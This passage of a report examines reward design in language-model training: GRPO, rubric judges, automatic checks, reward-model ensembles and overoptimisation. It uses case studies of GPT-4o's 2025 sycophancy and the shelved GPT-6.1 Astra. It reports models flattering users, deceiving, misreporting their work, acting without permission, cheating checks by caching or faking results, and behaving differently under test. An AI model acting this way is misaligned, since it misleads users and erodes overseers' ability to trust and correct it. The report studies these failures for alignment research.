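| Method | Networks | Total weights |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | policy, reference, reward, value | 2.7 trillion |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy, reference, reward | 2.0 trillion |
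| GRPO with automatic checks | policy, reference | 1.3 trillion |

These totals understate the memory needed for training, because the networks being trained also need space for their updates. But the networks don't all have to be in GPU memory at once. DeepSeek moves each one to ordinary memory or disk when a phase of training no longer uses it, which saves space but takes time.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm DeepSeek used, replaces the value model with a comparison. It generates a group of answers to the same question and calculates the advantage of each answer from the group's rewards:

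$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

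DeepSeek's second reason for dropping the value model, besides memory, is that a reasoning model often revises its work, so the first half of a response may not predict the final reward well. The same problem arises when an assistant asks a question, because the value of asking depends on what happens later. AssistanceZero used a value estimate, but this added little overhead because the same small network produced it and the assistant's other predictions.

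DeepSeek preferred GRPO to PPO mainly because GRPO needed less memory, computation and tuning. When DeepSeek tested both on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well.

GRPO can train on hidden goals, but dividing by the standard deviation can then favour the behaviour with the lower average reward. In the earlier example, 60% of users want a report edited for directors and the rest for engineers. The right edit scores 10, the wrong one 0, and asking before editing 9. Suppose the assistant edits for directors at once in half of a group's conversations and asks first in the other half, and the simulated user has the same hidden goal in all of them. If the readers are directors, editing at once scores 1 point more than asking. If they are engineers, it scores 9 points less. Dividing by the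 standard deviation turns both gaps into advantages of +1 for the higher-scoring choice and −1 for the other. Editing at once scores higher 60% of the time, so the policy learns to stop asking, even though asking scores 3 points more on average.

A developer could fix this by leaving out the division or by drawing a new goal for each conversation, though comparisons would then be noisier. A method designed for questions with one correct answer may therefore need changes before it can train an assistant to be uncertain.

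### What supplies the reward in 2026

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still used rules and test cases to reward tasks that are easy to verify, but it replaced the conventional reward model for other tasks. For those, DeepSeek wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response, and had the model being trained judge responses against them. Training improves the model's judging along with its writing. DeepSeek says it made this change because conventional reward models need extensive human annotation, while this method needs very little, and because a judge that can reason gives more robust scores.

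A rubric is more informative than one overall score, but whoever writes it must first decide what the user wants. "The conclusions come first" is a good criterion if directors will read the report and a poor one if engineers need to repeat the tests. With a single rubric for the prompt, the assistant learns to satisfy whichever reader the rubric's writer had in mind. A developer could bring the training closer to an assistance game by writing a rubric for each kind of reader and not telling the assistant which one will be used to score its response.

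*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that rubrics "remain proxy objectives". The policy learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, and the rubric can become easier to exploit as the policy adapts. The paper separates judging errors from faults in the rubric. A better judge might remove the judging errors, but it would still reward the wrong edit if the rubric was based on a wrong assumption about the report's reader. Using the policy as its own judge adds a risk, because a model that wrongly treats a report as written for directors may do the same when it marks the edit.

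After training more than ten specialists, DeepSeek merged them into one model by distillation. This model writes responses, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialists. This stage has no separate reward for how well a conversation turned out. If none of the specialists has learned to act well under uncertainty about goals, the merged model is unlikely to learn to do so at this stage.

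The Chinese company Moonshot followed a similar plan for *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion weights. According to codepointer's blog post *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot trained nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one. In one set of tasks, the model is rewarded for writing graphics chip code that is correct and runs fast compared with an expert's version. Automatic checks evidently need defences against cheating too. Moonshot added penalties for tricks such as storing the results of earlier inputs, and a web development task earns nothing if the project doesn't build or the model fakes the result.

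Two smaller projects come closer to the language of uncertainty. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a research agent whose training used a fast AI judge to mark every result and a stronger judge only for the uncertain cases, in order to balance the quality of the reward against its cost. The uncertainty here is about a score, and the agent's goal stays fixed. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, lists "intent alignment" as one of three directions in which the company scaled up reinforcement learning for a coding model. So at least one developer treats the user's intent as something to train for. That doesn't require the model to assign probabilities to different possible intents, since it can also learn to follow detailed instructions more closely.

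### Why automatic rewards suit long tasks

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands before it finishes, and training needs many attempts at each task. Developers run each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the agent can't damage anything outside it. An automatic check can run in thousands of sandboxes at once, and its results are consistent.

In early 2025, DeepSeek wrote that it had not used large-scale reinforcement learning much for software engineering because evaluation took so long. For mathematics and short programs, it could avoid waiting for the checks by running them while the model generated other responses, and they took up no GPU memory. By 2026, one of DeepSeek's clusters could manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. According to codepointer, Kimi K3's training and testing used about 51 million sandboxes.

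Moonshot's system can save a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49. Fast pausing is useful because a sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's output, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. The system can also copy a finished sandbox so that a judge can test the result without changing the original.

None of this works with a person, who can't be saved and resumed between an agent's commands or react independently to 16 versions of the same conversation. A language model playing the user can do both. But each of its replies takes computation, and simulating a user requires a theory of how people behave, which a unit test doesn't.

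The sandboxes also weaken the argument that developers avoid assistance games simply because of the cost. Developers spent heavily to make one slow kind of training practical once they expected it to produce better coding agents. They could presumably do the same for simulated users if they trusted the resulting reward. Cost probably matters most when developers also doubt that the human model is good enough, since few companies would build such a system to train against unrealistic users.

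### A check needs a complete goal

For a task with an automatic check, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } y \text{ passes the check for prompt } x,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Whoever wrote the check had to decide what counts as success. Each of R1's mathematics problems came with a reference answer, and DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. In an assistance game's terms, the prompt fixes the goal, θ. The assistant may not know how to solve the problem, but only one goal is possible, so learning more about the goal can't help it. A response that asks a question instead of answering scores zero for accuracy.

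This is the right incentive for a well-posed mathematics problem, where the user has nothing to add. It is less suitable for software. R1's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The model received a fault report and the faulty code, and had to make the program pass a set of tests. DeepSeek describes the task as understanding the intent of the report, but the tests determine which interpretation counts as correct. If the report allows two behaviours and only one passes the tests, the model can look for clues in the code or choose the likelier behaviour. It can't ask the person who wrote the report, so it can improve its score only by guessing better.

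*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well finished models handle such gaps. In its main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge those customers twice.

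Their benchmark has 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that a program can check. Every requirement can be worked out from the project's code, records or behaviour, but the user's first instruction covers at most two of the five and is sometimes based on a wrong idea of what caused the problem. After each failed submission, a simulated user reports a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and gives a new instruction.

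The success rates of eight frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the models received the partial instruction instead of the full one. Giving them four submissions with feedback did not close the gap. The models scored 16 to 34 points higher when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when told to follow it literally, but still lower than with full information. Most failures came from poor use of evidence. For example, agents fixed the one case the user had reported but missed the rule behind it, or never opened the record that would have settled the question.

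Some loss was inevitable, because the models had to discover at least three requirements for themselves. The tasks were also designed to contain gaps, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about ordinary use. To study ordinary use, Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. The results fit the view that training on complete specifications leaves models poor at handling incomplete ones, but they don't establish it, because comparing finished models can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the rest of their training.

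The same work shows that an automatic reward can be used even when the instruction is incomplete. The researchers built a system that takes a fully specified task and removes most of the requirements from the instruction, but keeps them in the automatic check. They propose using such tasks for training as well as testing. An agent trained this way would gain from looking for what the user had left out. Human experts still have to review every task, which accounts for most of the cost.

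This would cover only part of what an assistance game covers. The missing requirements in these tasks are facts about the project, so an agent that investigates well enough can find them without knowing anything about the user's preferences. In the real sessions, 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project, and the agent would have had to get the rest from the user. For example, a project's files may show that customers must not pay twice without showing whether the user would rather have a quick repair today or a new payment system next month.

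### Explanations the developers don't give

The reasons Meta and DeepSeek give concern computation, memory, reward hacking, complicated pipelines, human annotation and benchmark results. Laidlaw and colleagues, who are outsiders, explain why assistance games have been neglected. Their explanation is plausible and fits the stated reasons, but the companies do not confirm it in these reports. The same caution applies to three other explanations.

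Competition is the most obvious reason developers may avoid assistance games. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that its model trails the best closed models by about three to six months in reasoning, and presents improvements to its training system partly as a way to speed up releases. Moonshot also compares Kimi K3 with named rivals. A company in this position will prefer a method that works with its existing system to one that might take a year to develop. But competition would also push companies towards assistance games if these made clearly better products. Competition therefore explains why developers are reluctant to risk using an unproven method, but the engineering difficulties better explain why the method is still unproven.

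Benchmarks may have a more direct influence, because developers use them to choose between methods. Meta cited one when it explained its preference for DPO. DeepSeek went further and trained a reward model on an AI judge's comparisons of responses, using the format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests. R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 during its last round of training, which introduced this reward model. Because the reward and the benchmark measured similar things, the improvement is a weaker sign of what users gained than it appears. If developers select methods by such scores, they will undervalue a method whose main benefit is a better result after three rounds of conversation.

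Benchmarks need not always discourage clarifying questions. The instruction that favours clarification came with the Arena-Hard format, so in this case a benchmark may have made training take a little more account of ambiguity. Researchers have also built tests with incomplete requests, and Liu and colleagues compare theirs with 13 earlier benchmarks, several of which let an agent recover missing requirements by asking. But developers still announce models mainly with scores on finished work. Moonshot's headline results for Kimi K3 covered command-line tasks, long programming tasks and finding information on the web. If companies began to advertise scores on incomplete requests, they would have a commercial reason to train for them, and it would be easier to tell how much the choice of benchmarks had mattered.

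The third explanation, that the people who train production models don't know the theory, doesn't fit Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to prevent the misuse and misalignment of advanced AI. Its first author, Rohin Shah, argued for assistance over reward learning with the pie example, and its last, Anca Dragan, co-authored the 2016 proposal. Another author, Scott Emmons, studied when assistants hide information. All three were at Google DeepMind when they did this work, so by April 2025 at least one frontier laboratory employed several experts on assistance games.

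Safety researchers who know the theory may have little say over the main reward used to train a company's products. Google also doesn't publish the full objective for its Gemini models, so any influence of these ideas would be hard to see. Some of these researchers may see no need to use the formal game. Shah has said that human feedback on whole interactions could be enough. Someone who thinks so would naturally try to change what the existing methods reward, which is much easier than replacing them.

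## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, then described the rewards it had used in training and the tests that had missed the problem. Developers rarely explain a failure in this much detail, so the incident is a useful example of what a developer changes when a proxy reward fails in public.

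### How the update passed its tests

When OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning, it scores each response using several reward signals, which reflect whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written rules for its models), and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves, but it hasn't published this weighting.

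The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

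Before the release, the results generally looked good in both OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't checking for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. It gave the good test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

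The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage. Training had just rewarded the model for getting a thumbs-up, so its ratings could improve even if its answers didn't. DeepSeek's Arena-Hard score had a similar weakness. OpenAI used the A/B result to help decide what to release to a service with 500 million weekly users.

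OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How a change of weights can favour flattery

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A user asks, "Is my report ready to send to the directors?" The main table contains an error. A candid response says no and points to the error, while a flattering one says that the report is excellent and should go out today. A quality signal gives the candid response 8 and the flattering one 5. An approval signal, which predicts thumbs-up ratings, gives them 4 and 9. If w is the weight on approval, the combined reward is

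$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{quality}}+w\,r_{\text{approval}}.$$

| Weight on approval | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Training favours the flattering response once the weight on approval passes 37.5%. Suppose the weight starts at 20% and a developer is considering two changes, each of which would add 10 percentage points. If the developer tests them separately, the weight is 30% in each test and training still favours the candid response. With both changes in place, the weight reaches 40% and training favours the flattering response. Something like this may be why OpenAI's changes looked harmless individually.

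With GRPO, even the narrow lead at 40% could be enough, because dividing by the standard deviation hides the size of the gap. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used this kind of algorithm.

### The repairs

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would let volunteers try some models early, in an "alpha" phase, and give more weight to hands-on testing. These measures affect which models reach the public, but they don't change what models are rewarded for in training.

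A shorter post from earlier the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, did promise changes to training. It attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction should be a better proxy, because the user who is pleased with the faulty report today will be less happy when the directors find the error. But it takes longer to measure and is harder to trace to a single response, and a user who never learns about the error will stay satisfied.

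OpenAI later added sycophancy to the reward itself. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the company's explanation that, for GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score "as a reward signal in training". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in reducing the problem. The company hasn't given a formula, but *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes a simple version of the idea. A small classifier reads the reward model's internal activations and produces a sycophancy score S, which in effect is subtracted from the original reward R:

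$$\hat R=R-\lambda S.$$

Suppose S is 1 for the flattering response and 0 for the candid one. With a 40% weight on approval, any λ above 0.2 makes the candid response score higher again.

A penalty like this can also fall on correct answers. If the report has no errors, "yes, send it" is the right answer, but a crude classifier may mistake it for flattery. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) tries to avoid this by splitting the reward into parts. It rewards the model for following the evidence it is given and for holding its position under pressure, and a separate term penalises flattery and hedging. This is a more careful proxy, but the reward still doesn't depend on a goal that only the user knows.

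### What an assistance game would have changed

In an assistance game, a thumbs-up has no value in itself. It is only evidence about whether the response served the user's goal, and often poor evidence. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that its response served the user. Users approve of 80% of responses that serve them and, because flattery is pleasant, 70% of those that don't. After a thumbs-up, the probability rises only to

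$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.7}\approx0.53.$$

The assistant learns very little from the rating and has no reason to seek more of them. But this depends on the human model's assumption that users approve of 70% of unhelpful responses. If the developer had assumed 10% instead, the same thumbs-up would raise the probability that the response was helpful to 89%, and the assistant would probably learn to flatter users. OpenAI made roughly the same mistake when it trusted approval too much as a sign of a good answer. An assistance game would not have prevented that mistake, but it would have made the assumption explicit. A developer could then check it by measuring how often people approve of advice that later turns out badly.

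Someone must also supply the true reward during training. In Minecraft, the training program had the blueprint. For factual questions, it can have the correct answer, though it may sometimes not need one. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which treats a group of responses to one question like survey responses. Each response includes an answer and a prediction of the other answers. The rule rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. On one dataset, this worked as well as training on the correct answers. However, rewarding the predictions alone reduced sycophancy nearly as much, and the paper doesn't establish why.

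No such method can determine whether a user should quit her job, because the answer depends on what she wants in life. A simulated user with an assigned goal could provide a true reward for that conversation, but the training would be limited by how accurately the simulation represented real users.

OpenAI accepts part of the case for treating users' goals as hidden when it says that "a single default can't capture every preference". Its remedy is to let users describe their preferences in custom instructions or pick from several personalities. This helps with preferences that people can state in advance, but it helps less with the user with the faulty report, who might choose a warm, encouraging personality and still want to hear about the error.

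Training towards particular values may make a model more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that sycophancy was above the neutral baseline in 19 of the 20 training runs that emphasised a value, such as mentorship, and below it in all 20 that suppressed one. Most of the individual differences were small compared with the margin of error, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single run.

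### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after it fell short in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026) said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

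The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Mint reprinted as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI still scrapped its release because of poor alignment results, keeping its promise that bad behaviour would block a launch. In 2025, it had released the GPT-4o update because it gave good results more weight than the testers' doubts.

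Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that a developer has to find the right line between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness". A developer who rewards finished tasks and penalises unauthorised actions has to balance the two amounts. If the penalty is too small, the model oversteps, and if it is too large, the model keeps stopping to ask. An assistance game doesn't remove this trade-off, because it also needs a figure for the harm an unwanted action does, but it gives the assistant a reason to ask less often when it already has good evidence of what the user wants.

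OpenAI has changed its rewards since 2025, though it hasn't announced a switch to hidden goals. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model released in early September 2026, the company says it improved alignment at every stage, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, 3.4% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts had a harmful or unauthorised outcome, compared with 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model had written instructions on when to seek approval. The results suggest that changes within the existing kind of training can greatly reduce such outcomes, although OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the rewards.

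The plan after GPT-6.1 was similar. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI would keep the base model, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning that rewards correct behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a safety approach of isolating models during research, testing and monitoring them in internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI also said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The response it has disclosed is therefore still mostly testing, monitoring and withholding models, combined with more detailed proxy rewards.

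### What testing misses and what it costs

Release tests can miss problems that nobody has thought of, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. *How we measure alignment* describes OpenAI's evaluations as "proxies" and says OpenAI often creates them after identifying a failure. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The tests still seem useful, since in one OpenAI study models that scored better on a test also tended to behave better in real use.

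Repeated use can make a test less reliable. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing. If a developer trains five faulty versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes is therefore optimising for the test, even if the test score is never part of the reward. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed.

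OpenAI hasn't published what any of these measures cost. The 2025 fixes were probably cheap, since they mainly required new test conversations, volunteers and some delay. A new training method would have needed realistic simulated users and a long period of experiments, and it might not have made the product better.

By 2026, the existing approach had also come to require a lot of time and resources. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company said it had begun monitoring all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for outside customers, at "significant compute cost". It then abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 but kept the base model, which preserved much of the investment.

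A company that accepts these costs could probably afford a large experiment with assistance games too. But OpenAI can add a test or a penalty to its existing system and soon see whether it helps, while an assistance game may not help until the simulated users, their goals and the rewards are all good enough.

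## Reward-model ensembles

A developer can add some uncertainty to RLHF while keeping the same human comparisons, policy and training algorithm. The developer fits several reward models to the comparisons instead of one, which is called an ensemble, and trusts a score less when the models disagree on it. This is probably the easiest way to make training account for uncertainty, and Google has used a related method in released models.

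### When a higher score means a worse answer

Ensembles are a response to overoptimisation, in which the proxy score rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true quality with people would have taken a huge number of ratings, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers fitted smaller proxy reward models to those labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

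They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here d measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting model, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the improvement. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. A developer who optimises to twice the peak distance therefore ends up with a policy no better than the starting model, although its proxy score is higher than ever.

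Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. In this set-up, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that optimise the policy directly on comparisons, as Meta did with DPO.

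### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained k reward models on the same comparisons from different random starts. They tested three rules for turning the k scores into one reward:

$$\text{mean: }\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \text{minimum: }\min_i R_i,\qquad \text{mean minus variance: }\frac1k\sum_i R_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

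Suppose three reward models score two edits of a report. Edit A gets 8, 8 and 2, and edit B gets 5 from all three. A's scores differ from their mean of 6 by 2, 2 and −4, so their variance is (4 + 4 + 16) ÷ 3 = 8. With λ = 0.5, the rules give these rewards:

| Rule | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5 |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 5 |

A scores higher under the mean, and B scores higher under the other two rules. The mean offers only partial protection, since one model that badly overrates a response can still raise the average. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, but a single model that underrates a good response can give it a low score. The third rule lets the developer choose how much disagreement should count. In this example, A would still score higher with any λ below 0.125.

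All of this requires the models to score on a common scale, which standard training doesn't ensure. A reward model is trained only on the gap between two scores, so all its scores for a given prompt could be 10 points higher without changing its predictions. If that happened in one of the three models, the minimum would exclude that model's scores and the variance would be large for every response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

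The problem is more serious when all the models make the same mistake. Suppose edit C comes with a message calling the user's report brilliant, and all three models give it 9 when it deserves 3. The variance is zero, so C gets 9 under every rule and beats both A and B. This could easily happen, because the models learn from the same raters. If OpenAI had trained five reward models on the thumbs-up data behind its sycophantic GPT-4o update, all five might have learned to score flattery highly.

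### What the first experiments found

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts their errors. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network on people's comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a new final layer and a different random sample of the data. In a version of the experiment where they knew the right probabilities, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement always rose with error.

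Gleave and Irving also used the ensemble's disagreement to select 4,096 comparisons for training, expecting the most disputed ones to be the most informative. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on a random selection. The researchers suspected that the ensemble's models were too similar because they shared their pretraining.

Coste and colleagues got much better results. They used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion weights and ensembles of five smaller reward models. People often disagree about which response is better, so in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Ensembles that used the minimum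 or the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but those that used the mean did when labels were noisy.

PPO was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5 times during training under the mean, which does not penalise disagreement, but by only about 20% under the variance rule. Under the mean, the policy had evidently been moving towards responses that some of the models overrated.

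The results from Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, are less encouraging. They are also probably closer to practice, because two of the three tasks used comparisons made by people. The team pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On data similar to their training data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. The largest ones predicted people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with 71.4% accuracy, plus or minus 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

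Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked best. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, the summaries they chose beat those from the starting model 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

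The researchers examined the responses and found faults that no ensemble had prevented. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's responses after training against an ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers that could have been wrong. All the members of the ensemble gave these habits high scores, so their scores did not reveal the faults.

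Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to give good uncertainty estimates for close calls but underestimate uncertainty about examples far from their training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such examples. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less accurate a reward model is on them. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the policy's response resembled the training data, but on only 58.1% when the response contained tokens the data did not support, compared with 50% for random guessing.

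### Better uses of disagreement

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses the uncertainty to adjust the KL penalty instead of the score. It multiplies the penalty for each response by the variance of that response's scores, so the policy can move freely away from the starting model where the reward models agree but has to stay close to it where they disagree.

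In a toy problem with three options, where the worst option also had the least reliable estimate, ordinary optimisation had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than choosing at random. The variance-weighted penalty cut that chance to 0.15%. The researchers then trained 80 policies with each method for several small language models, the largest with 7 billion weights. Results varied less from run to run with the new method, which makes a bad outcome less likely but doesn't guarantee a better average. Banerjee and colleagues note that the ordinary method may get higher reward when the estimates are accurate.

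This approach could make shared errors worse. All three models gave the flattering edit a 9, so the variance is zero and the policy receives no penalty for moving towards it. Ordinary RLHF would at least have applied the usual KL penalty. Exact agreement is rare in practice, but the variance penalty would still be weakest for errors that all the models share.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules of Coste and colleagues are versions of one formula. They treat the reward r as a random quantity with a distribution p, which the ensemble's scores approximate, and replace it with

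$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Low scores dominate the average inside the logarithm, which makes the result pessimistic. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β). Because β is set to the weight of the KL penalty, the developer no longer has to choose λ separately.

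Edit A's scores aren't bell-shaped, and the variance rule penalizes them too heavily. With β = 1, the full formula gives A about 3.1 and the variance rule gives it 2. With β = 0.5, the results are about 2.5 and −2, and the latter is lower than all three models' scores. A developer who sets λ too high could therefore reject good responses because of one outlying score.

Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the typical error is about 71% with five models. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 models.

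Hahami and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, a single model that outputs a range of possible scores. They support the proposal with mathematics but haven't tested it by training a policy. One version of the model treats the weights of the final layer as uncertain and calculates the mean and variance of the score in a single pass. Another learns the quantiles of the score directly, and training can then reward the policy for raising the lower ones. The usual training data make accurate estimates difficult, because a comparison normally records only which response won. A pair that split the raters 51 to 49 therefore looks the same as one that split them 99 to 1.

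### Errors that all the models share

Adding more reward models helps less than it might seem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the number of independent judges that J correlated judges are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

If ρ is 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

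They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Three scores of 9 could mean that the edit is excellent or that all three models have overrated it by 6 points. To tell which, the developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble. Another AI judge may not be enough, because random errors in its ratings look like a shared error in the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining two outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge.

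A program could check that every number in the edited report matches the original. This would catch wrong numbers in an edit that all the reward models had overrated because it read well, but it would not catch an accurate edit meant for the wrong readers.

### What k models cost

With k reward models, the developer has to fit all k, keep them available during training and run each one on every response, so their size matters a great deal. The five that Coste and colleagues used in most experiments had 44 million weights each, together only about 16% of the size of the policy. With models the size of DeepSeek's R1, using five reward models instead of one would raise the total for GRPO from 2.0 to 4.7 trillion weights.

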